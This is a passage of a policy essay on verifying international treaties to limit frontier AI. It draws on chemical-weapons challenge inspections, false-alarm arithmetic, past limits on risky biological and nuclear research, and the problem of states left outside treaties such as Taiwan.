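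Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as this happens, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of verification do. They also point out that if inspectors track every new chip, the search matters mainly at the start, because a secret site could not get more chips later. The treaty body should therefore do most of its searching in the first year or two.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

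Under the CWC, any party can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. Inspectors can arrive at its border as little as 12 hours after it receives notice. The state may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, and it can cover equipment or papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members).

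No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, though several have accused others of violations. The United States, for example, accused Iran for years. When reports of chemical attacks in Syria resumed in 2014, the OPCW's director-general created two special teams with the Syrian government's consent. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) thinks that governments feared the political risks of a formal challenge and that a failed one might have damaged the procedure itself.

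The executive council had even given states an easier option for Syria. Its decision of September 2013 required inspectors to visit any site that a party linked to the Syrian weapons programme, and the council could not stop them. No party used this option either. The special teams did valuable work, but they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. They also lacked a mandate negotiated by the parties, which made it easier for critics to accuse them of bias. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons, far more than it had declared.

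Several things discourage governments from requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it knows about the site. If the accusation is right, the accused state may have nearly five days to clean up, and an inspection that finds nothing will look like proof of innocence. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. A powerful ally of the accused can make these problems worse, as Russia did for Syria, and the accuser usually has other ways to act, such as imposing sanctions or publishing its evidence. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 before bombing suspected weapons sites, at least one of which was a questionable target.

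States still avoid challenge inspections. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, in November 2026, accused Russia of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. It asked the OPCW to identify those responsible and urged Sudan to investigate allegations against its own forces, but it did not announce a challenge inspection against either country. Both sets of allegations are about use on a battlefield, where a special investigation of the attacks may suit the evidence better than a factory visit.

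The right to demand a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even if no country has used it, because a government cannot be certain that none will. But the deterrent must weaken each time a country accuses another of cheating and does not demand an inspection. By 2026 a government with a powerful ally had little reason to fear an inspection.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, propose an AI treaty under which an inspection can begin without any government accusing another or disclosing its intelligence. A permanent monitoring network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteer. A large enough anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors would also visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites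 when a party asked.

Their plan calls for an inspectorate like the OPCW, which has long experience with private industry, and a network like the one that detects nuclear tests. The Uppsala data give some support for this mix, since inspectorates that belong to an international organisation use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Staffing would be harder, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

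An automatic trigger would solve the diplomatic part of the problem, but inspectors would still need access to the site. North Korea refused when the IAEA asked to see its suspected waste sites. A treaty would therefore have to make refusing an automatic inspection a violation in itself. The suspected country would also supply some of the data and could delay or falsify its power records, so the network should compare those records with satellite images and exporters' figures.

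Governments would still argue, but about how large an anomaly must be to count, and before anyone knew which countries the rule would affect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that threshold for later work. It matters because a trigger sensitive enough to catch most cheats will also catch many countries that have done nothing wrong.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a treaty has 200 parties and that 2 percent of them, or four, are cheating. Its monitoring system flags 80 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest states each year. On average it flags 3.2 of the four cheats and 9.8 of the 196 honest states. The chance that a flagged state is cheating is

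(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25.

Only about one flagged state in four is guilty, even though the system correctly clears 95 percent of honest states. Honest states outnumber cheats by 49 to 1, so the 5 percent that are wrongly flagged outnumber the cheats that are caught.

The next table shows what would improve this.

| Change to the system | Cheats flagged | Honest states flagged | Share of flagged states that are cheating |
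|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| It catches every cheat | 4 | 9.8 | 29% |
| It flags only 1 percent of honest states | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |
| It covers only 40 capable states, including all four cheats | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| A second, independent check of each flagged state, equally accurate | 2.6 | 0.5 | 84% |

Reducing false alarms makes each alarm much more reliable evidence of a secret programme, while catching more cheats hardly changes its reliability. Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm helps most, but it lets another cheat escape in most years. It also works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Satellite images and power records would often be wrong together, because a cryptocurrency mine looks suspicious in both. Records of chip sales or a whistleblower's account would be a better second source.

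Two rivals might tolerate one false alarm about every ten years. At the same rate per state, a treaty with 200 parties would produce almost ten a year, and about 40 percent of honest states would face at least one over a decade if the errors were random. If every alarm led to a public accusation, governments would soon stop trusting the system, and cheats could dismiss alarms about them as errors.

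Monitoring individual buildings would produce more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If monitoring wrongly flagged 5 percent of them a year, inspectors would have 500 to 1,500 innocent sites to visit. If it covered only sites above 10 megawatts, of which there are perhaps 335 to 1,325, the number would fall to between 17 and 66, which a small inspectorate could manage.

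The response to an alarm should therefore start with a private question to the government concerned, which can often explain a new factory or a mislabelled shipment within days. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can already ask the executive council to help clear up a doubt, and can call for a special meeting of all parties if the doubt remains after 60 days. That is far too slow for AI, since a large site could finish a forbidden run within days. A deadline of a few days, followed by an automatic visit, would suit AI better. Visits should also be common enough that receiving one carries no stigma, as with a tax audit.

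Limiting monitoring to capable states would save the most work, but other states would have to accept rules that treat countries differently. India's insistence on equal treatment in the BWC talks suggests that some would object. A treaty could meet this objection by applying the same monitoring to any party whose computing capacity exceeds a fixed level.

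## Restricting research itself

A monitoring system based on computing capacity depends on dangerous work continuing to need a lot of it, but better methods reduce the amount needed each year. Some draft treaties therefore add research restrictions, which limit what people may investigate or publish rather than what they may build or own.

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. The latter could include methods for training one model across many small sites.

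Treaties can't rely on equipment limits in biology, so knowledge is the main thing left to restrict. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could already assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence, but they lacked a credible example of a virus that would start a new pandemic.

Supporters of research restrictions can point out that nobody can withdraw a published method once thousands of people have read it, whereas inspectors can dismantle a centrifuge. Opponents reply that a treaty would have to define dangerous results before anyone had found them, that the same results often help people build defences, and that scientists outside the treaty may make the discovery themselves. The weight these objections deserve depends partly on how earlier attempts by governments and scientists to limit research turned out.

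### Who obeyed earlier limits

| Limit | Who had to comply or agreed to | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy, from 1946 | Everyone under American law | Other governments |
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75, and the rules that followed | At first volunteers, then institutions with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Private companies, secret weapons programmes |
| Transmissible bird flu, 2012–13 | About 40 researchers who signed a pledge | Everyone else |
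| Gain-of-function research, from 2014 | Recipients of US federal money | Most privately funded laboratories, other countries |
| Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | Volunteers, and later recipients of US federal money | Most privately funded laboratories, other countries |

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about bomb design and the production of fissile material secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death. American weapons research continued inside government laboratories. The law also stopped the sharing of this information with Britain, a wartime partner, which tested its own bomb in 1952. Spies helped the Soviet Union to test one in 1949, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it would have succeeded within another year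 or two without them.

Withholding research can alert rivals to its importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Secrecy probably delayed other countries somewhat, but the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium did more to limit the bomb's spread.

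Biologists started the next pause themselves in July 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists in open laboratories apparently complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The NIH turned these into guidelines in 1976 and banned six types of experiment, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money for such research, though many companies are thought to have followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the bans after the work proved safe.

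Some of the restricted work moved abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because no American laboratory available to it was secure enough for the NIH's rules. The experiment failed, and Genentech, a Californian start-up, became the first to make human insulin, using a synthetic gene that the strictest rules did not cover. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but their government was already building its secret biological weapons programme.

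The bird-flu dispute began in 2011, when Dutch and American teams adapted the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, though it had no power to make them. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them in full. The Dutch government had made its team apply for an export licence before publishing, which shows that a state can treat a scientific paper as a controlled export.

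### American limits on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a microbe in ways that may make it deadlier, more infectious or harder to treat. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered 21 projects at first, but the NIH exempted ten of them. In 2016 the agency also decided that the pause did not cover hybrid bat coronaviruses that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance was making with a laboratory in Wuhan. The researchers had to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original, and the agency relied on them to do so. The NIH later said that EcoHealth had not reported such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

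A review process replaced the pause in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and the NIH began suspending grants under its *Implementation Update* (2025). The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign group, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. An NIH official listed 172 more for possible suspension. The government missed its own deadlines for new rules, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The order therefore seems to have stopped some ordinary medical research but not all of the risky work it targeted.

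In July 2026, the U.S. government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal money for experiments likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist a useful drug, if the result could seriously harm society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change and reads it as covering experiments like those on bird flu in 2011.

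Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. A new federal board reviews borderline cases and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow these rules. American rules generally apply to private research only if it uses certain listed pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The policy says that a complete ban would need new legislation.

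Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a group of agencies will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a dangerous virus with AI, but not to make the virus.

### Mirror-image bacteria

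The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked colleagues not to make one and funders not to pay for it. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

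Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells but gave up that goal. Since July 2026, American policy has counted making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Work on mirror molecules continues because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them good drugs. Scientists disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins, because it has legitimate uses but would also bring researchers closer to making a whole mirror organism.

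Restricting research could hardly be easier than in this case. Few people wanted the organism, most of the medical benefits are available without it, and the warning came years before anyone could make it. Bird-flu researchers, by contrast, had already finished experiments and built careers on them, and they could plausibly claim that the results would help the world prepare for a pandemic.

### Steinbruner's licensing system

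Most of these limits depended on volunteers or on one country's funding. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, wanted a mandatory worldwide system. The main worry was that scientists would create something dangerous by mistake. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported altering the mousepox virus so that it killed even vaccinated animals. American rules alone would not be enough, because about 60 percent of the papers submitted in 2002 to the American Society for Microbiology's journals had authors from other countries.

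The full plan, by Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, would license laboratories and everyone doing the covered research in them, including students and technicians. Reviewers would have to approve each project in advance, at one of three levels:

- Local committees would review work that might make a fairly harmless microbe dangerous.
- National authorities would review work that increases the danger of listed agents such as anthrax.
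- An international authority would review work with the most dangerous agents, such as smallpox, or work that might create something worse.

Reviewers would ask, for instance, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The international authority could demand relevant information even if a company called it a trade secret or a government called it classified. In rare cases it could approve a project but limit who saw the results. Officials would check compliance by comparing project reports with published papers and patents. Steinbruner and colleagues estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or billions if the authority also funded research on diseases that matter to poorer countries. That funding would give those countries a reason to join.

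No government took up the plan, which needed a treaty that nearly every country would ratify. Harris presented it to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2008). Brickley reports in *Science police needed?* that scientists usually reacted badly to it. The plan's top level was meant for research that could endanger a large part of humanity, but the sample list included all work with agents that need maximum containment. These include Ebola, which spreads too poorly between people to pose that danger.

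Parts of Steinbruner's design already exist. A World Health Organization committee oversees smallpox research at the two laboratories that officially hold the virus. The American policy of 2026 has institutional committees and a national board, but no licences for private laboratories and no international level of oversight. King's College London points out that most countries lack comprehensive national systems for biosafety and biosecurity, so members of a treaty on Steinbruner's model would have to spend its first years building them.

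### Esvelt's pandemic test ban

Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a much narrower treaty. It would ban the handful of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, and the publication of their results. He models it on the nuclear test ban, because he thinks nobody can be confident that a virus would spread among people until someone has tested it.

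Outsiders could not detect a secret virus test because, unlike a nuclear test, it does not shake the ground. Esvelt thinks this matters less than it seems. Anyone can fake laboratory data, so others would not believe a rogue government or terrorist who claimed to have found such a virus. The treaty would only have to stop reputable scientists from doing the experiments and publishing the results. The ban on publishing would be unusually easy to verify because papers are public.

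A rough calculation supports the ban. Esvelt says that at any time nature contains more than 100 viruses capable of causing a pandemic for every severe pandemic that occurs in a century. Any one of them therefore has at most about a 1 percent chance of causing a natural pandemic in a century, or 0.01 percent a year. If publishing a virus's identity creates a 1 percent yearly chance that someone deliberately releases it, that risk is about 100 times the natural risk, which is the most the research could remove.

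The 1 percent figure is a guess based on a few past killers with scientific training, such as Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist. The cult's failure with anthrax suggests that the figure may be too high. But publication would do more harm than good even if the estimate were fifty times too high, because the two risks are equal only when the chance of deliberate release falls to 0.01 percent a year. The calculation leaves out what scientists might learn about related viruses. It also leaves out the possibility that someone could release several viruses at once, which would make publication more harmful.

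Esvelt would also make institutions liable if their work leads to a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths, even when someone else misuses it. They would have to insure against this liability. Insurers would then have to price the risk, and laboratories doing the riskiest work would pay the most.

Artificial intelligence could weaken the ban. In 2022 Esvelt argued that computers could not predict which viruses would cause a pandemic, and would struggle to learn without data from the banned experiments. If AI systems learn to do so from other data, they could identify these viruses without any laboratory test. A treaty written now should cover published predictions as well as experiments, whereas American policy exempts computational work. It would also need a second barrier, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who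 asked American lawmakers to require sellers to do this, because AI may make the knowledge easier to get.

### Checking limits on AI research

AI research leaves even less to inspect than virology does, because much of it is writing code and running experiments on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with a ban, but does not settle which research the ban should cover. The last column of the table covers what would happen if AI systems did most of the work.

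| Target | Methods | Examples | If AI systems do most of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Fewer people know about a project, so fewer can report it |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance review of research plans | Inspectors can log what AI systems do, but sworn statements by staff are worth less |
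| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code and on the tasks that models perform | These checks matter more, but cover only known chips |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Securing training methods, and models able to do AI research | These measures matter most, and nobody can reverse a leak |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to detect secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, which could report a violation without showing inspectors the rest of a company's code.

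One of the checks on chips is for inspectors to review the code for all training runs at large data centres and reject unfamiliar methods. This would work whether people or machines did the research. A secret team might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but most of the computing power is in large data centres, so the team could make little use of the method unless it also had a large hidden site.

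The discovery itself may be impossible to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in about three days at half their theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so its hardware limit would not hinder such work. Inspectors have a better chance of noticing work on innovations that help only at large scale.

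People are easier to track, for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI, though definitions range from a few thousand staff at leading companies to tens of millions of software engineers. A treaty body could keep a register of 30,000 people and interview a sample of them each year. Scher guesses that criminalizing restricted research would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave.

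That guess would matter a great deal if it were right. Suppose that the remaining share of effort is *e*, and that the yearly rate of improvement falls in proportion to *e*^*λ*. If *λ* is 1, a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the improvement. If *λ* is less than 1, it gives more, because many researchers duplicate one another's work. A state with a fixed budget that needs a hundredfold improvement in methods would then wait

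*t* = ln(100) / (*e*^*λ* ln *g*) years,

where *g* is the yearly gain before the ban. With *g* at 3, the wait is 4.2 years without a ban. With a tenth of the effort left, it becomes 42 years if *λ* is 1 and 13 years if *λ* is one half. Even the shorter delay would be worth a lot to a treaty that also limits computing power.

Automation could undo most of this slowdown. If the number of researchers fell from 30,000 to between 300 and 3,000, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could add the equivalent of 1,250 more, assuming each eight-chip server did the work of ten people. The figure of ten is hypothetical, and the AI systems would also need chips for experiments. The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, though, and its owner can copy it. If hidden AI systems brought total effort back to half its former level, the 42-year wait would shrink to about eight years. Scher expects AI to do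 a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty enters into force, and names secret data centres as the hardest problem.

A research ban that began before AI systems could do research well would have to restrain tens of thousands of identifiable people. A later ban would have to control every copy of a capable model and the chips to run it, and it could not recall models that the public had already downloaded. Automation would help inspectors in one way, because constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal objections than constantly monitoring a person.

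### Bostrom's argument for stronger policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, at some level of technology civilisation would almost certainly be devastated, for example by the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, unless it had far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as unproven but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

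In the main hypothetical example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban research in nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists affected by the ban would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret independently. Mirror bacteria do not present this dilemma yet, and scientists could describe the danger openly because making the organism would still take many years of difficult work.

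Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance. To see why, suppose that one capable person in a million attempts mass murder each year. With 30,000 capable people, there would be one attempt about every 33 years. With ten million, there would be ten a year, and the police would have to stop 99.7 percent of them to bring the risk back to its earlier level. Supporters of civil liberties therefore have a reason to accept some limits on research, since restricting a few hundred laboratories today might make it unnecessary to watch millions of people later.

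One reply is that the remedy could also be catastrophic. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited, that a world government could become a lasting totalitarian state because it would have no foreign rivals to show its subjects an alternative. A surveillance system able to stop every terrorist could also stop every dissident. Bostrom acknowledges that other considerations affect whether such a system would be desirable, and does not claim to settle the matter. But anyone who uses the hypothesis to justify surveillance has to compare the danger of totalitarianism with the danger that surveillance is meant to prevent, and nobody has good estimates of either.

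The physicist David Deutsch has argued that civilisations perish because they do not know enough to solve their problems, so slowing research can itself be dangerous. In terms of the urn, a white ball drawn today may make a later black ball harmless. Esvelt's plan partly follows this reasoning, since it delays dangerous discoveries while governments stock better respirators and install germicidal lights that could kill more than 90 percent of airborne microbes within seconds. Such defences protect people without surveillance. They may not exist for every technology, but where they do, a research restriction only has to last until they are in place.

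Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. Countries could adopt these by treaty without accepting the case for watching everyone.

### What research restrictions would cost

The tuberculosis grants suspended in 2025 show the most immediate harm from restricting research. Forty organisations warned in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025) that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests. The society objected similarly to the 2026 policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Esvelt maintains that vaccine research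 does not need the experiments in the proposed test ban. This is more plausible for a handful of experiments than it would be for the seven broad outcomes in the American policy.

A ban on AI research would be harder to keep narrow. Methods that make training cheaper also make medical and scientific models cheaper, and would help poorer countries most. Drafters could exempt whole fields, but inspectors would then have to judge whether a new method for designing drugs would also improve general-purpose AI.

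Scientists would also lose privacy. Scher's list includes software that monitors employees' devices, secure offices without personal phones, and lie detectors, which researchers have not shown to be reliable for screening. Some of these measures can do harm even when no one has violated the treaty. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department looked for economic espionage and investigated many academics of Chinese descent. Several cases collapsed, and more Chinese-born scientists left the United States.

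Governments could abuse the powers deliberately. They could punish critics by denying them research licences, and inspectors could pass a rival's discoveries to their own country's companies. Steinbruner and colleagues expected that preventing such abuse would be harder in the long run than securing compliance. They wanted penalties for leaking scientists' disclosures, and expected that American scientists would need a right to appeal refusals in court. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. These safeguards would work best in countries with independent courts. In a dictatorship, the government that enforces the treaty would also decide who counts as a dangerous researcher, so a treaty should let scientists complain directly to the international body.

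Researchers may also emigrate. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001 during the American dispute over funding embryo research, though no large exodus followed. A ban with prison sentences would give people a stronger reason to leave than a loss of grants did. If most capable countries joined the treaty, researchers who wanted to continue would have few places to go, but a country that stayed out could gain expertise that would otherwise take it years to develop.

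## Which countries would be left outside

Countries stay outside treaties for such different reasons that a remedy for one may be useless for another. South Sudan and Israel are both outside the CWC, but South Sudan has said that it wants to join, while Israel signed in 1993 and has declined to ratify ever since. A drafter can expect five kinds of outsider:

| Kind of outsider | Example | What it could do to a treaty |
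|---|---|---|
| Capable state that refuses | India and the NPT | Do the restricted work itself |
| Party that withdraws | North Korea and the NPT | Use what it built or learned as a member |
| State with little capacity that could host the work | Malaysia and rented AI chips, if it stayed out | Give foreign companies a place to work |
| State with no say in the terms | Most of Africa in AI talks so far | Refuse to join, or join and not enforce the rules |
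| Territory that cannot join because its status is disputed | Taiwan | Supply equipment that inspectors have no right to count |

### Why capable states refuse

India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The CWC had 193 parties in August 2025, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025).

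India's reasons for staying out of the NPT combine rivalry, prestige and an objection to unequal terms. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The NPT then recognised only countries that had tested before 1967 as nuclear powers. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up the weapons that China was allowed to keep. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called this "nuclear apartheid". Prestige is harder to measure, but all five recognised nuclear powers have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and India has long wanted one.

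India and Pakistan both joined the CWC, which has the same rules for everyone, so their objection to the NPT's unequal terms seems to have been partly sincere. India admitted to having a stock of mustard gas, which it finished destroying in 2009. But chemical weapons were also much easier to give up than nuclear weapons, and India refused the nuclear test ban, which also has the same rules for everyone. Indian diplomats argued that countries that had already carried out hundreds of tests could keep improving their weapons by computer simulation.

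Pakistan stayed out of the NPT mostly because of India. It began its weapons programme after losing the war of 1971, and for years it offered to join the treaty if India did. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and its governments have put regional peace ahead of joining. Hiroshima for Peace notes that India, Pakistan and Israel all let the IAEA inspect the particular facilities they declare, so none of the three is completely outside the system.

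The CWC's holdouts in the Middle East are waiting for each other. Egypt has promised to join if Israel joins the NPT. Israel has said it would ratify the CWC if the region's other holdouts joined, but it is also reluctant to let inspectors into its military bases. Negotiators cannot resolve this in a treaty about chemicals, because Egypt demands a change in Israel's nuclear policy.

A regional conflict does not keep a country out of the Chemical Weapons Convention forever. In 2006 Lebanon and Syria were giving the conflict in their region as their reason for not joining. The OPCW's director-general, Rogelio Pfirter, rejected that excuse because so many countries in war zones had joined, according to Dawn's *N. Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban*. Lebanon joined in 2008. Syria, which had chemical weapons, joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had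 killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

North Korea does not answer the OPCW's letters. South Sudan's absence from the Chemical Weapons Convention probably has more to do with a weak government than with policy. In 2017, Arab News reported, a South Sudanese official said the country had "no reason to sit on the fence", but almost eight years later it was still sending observers instead of joining.

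### Members that leave and countries that host

Withdrawal from arms-control treaties is extremely rare, according to Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018). Palestine prompted that comment by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention at the end of 2017, cancelling its accession ten days later, and joining again in May 2018.

Withdrawal has since become less rare. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Each of them borders Russia, which never joined the ban and has mined large parts of Ukraine. A country outside a treaty can therefore weaken it by making its neighbours doubt that it is safe to stay in. A country that left an AI treaty would also keep the chips it had bought as a member and would know a good deal about how the inspectors work.

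Countries that could host restricted work have weaker reasons to refuse a treaty, because they want the business rather than the technology. In shipping, for example, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. They have joined the main safety treaties, partly because ports elsewhere can detain ships that don't meet the required standards. Malaysia, where ByteDance rents computing power, would probably face similar incentives. A treaty should count such a country as capable from the start, even if none of its own companies could train a large model.

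### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a treaty that relies on counting chips would be hard to run without its cooperation. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it normally cannot join UN treaties. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) called it a "paradoxical outsider" to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which need its cooperation but cannot admit it.

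Nuclear inspectors found a way around this for Taiwan. The government in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China, ratified the NPT in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN. Beijing took over the seat in 1971, and when it joined the NPT in 1992, it called Taipei's ratification illegal. Taiwan says it still follows the treaty, and the United States regards it as bound, according to the White House's *Taiwan 123 Agreement*, a nuclear cooperation agreement that President Obama sent to Congress in 2014.

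The inspections rest on an agreement that the IAEA, the United States and Taiwan signed in December 1971. It covered only nuclear material and equipment that came from the United States. Taiwan later agreed to treat everything nuclear on the island as if it were American, including uranium from Australia and Canada, so inspectors can check all of it. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the stricter measures of the Additional Protocol by an exchange of letters. No significant nuclear programme had done so before. Washington ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, so an officially private institute signs for the United States and a "representative office" signs for Taiwan.

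The arrangement has worked well, and the IAEA has repeatedly concluded that all of Taiwan's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Much of the success is due to American leverage. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence, and gave up its weapons work under American pressure. The 2014 agreement bars Taiwan from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and lets the United States send its own inspectors if the IAEA's inspections stop.

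Taiwan declared in 2002 that it fully complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no agreement like the three-way nuclear one that would let inspectors confirm this. Hong Kong and Macao send their declarations to the OPCW through Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), but Taiwan would be very unlikely to accept that route.

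Taiwan's position outside the CWC has also complicated trade. CWC parties may not send the most dangerous chemicals to non-parties, and they need a certificate from the buyer's government to send the bulk industrial chemicals in Schedule 3. An American diplomatic cable from 2007, WikiLeaks' *Cable 07TAIPEI550*, reported that China called its own shipments to Taiwan "internal transfers", exempt from the export rules. Chinese sellers accepted a certificate from a private Taiwanese trade association instead. They came to supply about half of Taiwan's imports of these chemicals, and Taiwanese officials gave the easier paperwork as one reason. An AI treaty could face the same problem in reverse if Beijing called chip shipments from Taiwan to the mainland domestic transfers that it did not have to report.

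The United States has already had to improvise to involve Taiwan in an AI partnership. Pax Silica, its non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Taiwan was not one of them, but it endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable partner.

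A statement of principles would not let anyone count chips. An AI treaty has better options:

- **A three-way agreement.** The treaty's inspectorate, the United States and Taiwan could copy the nuclear arrangement, treating every advanced chip made on the island as if it came under American controls. Most of these chips have American designers anyway.
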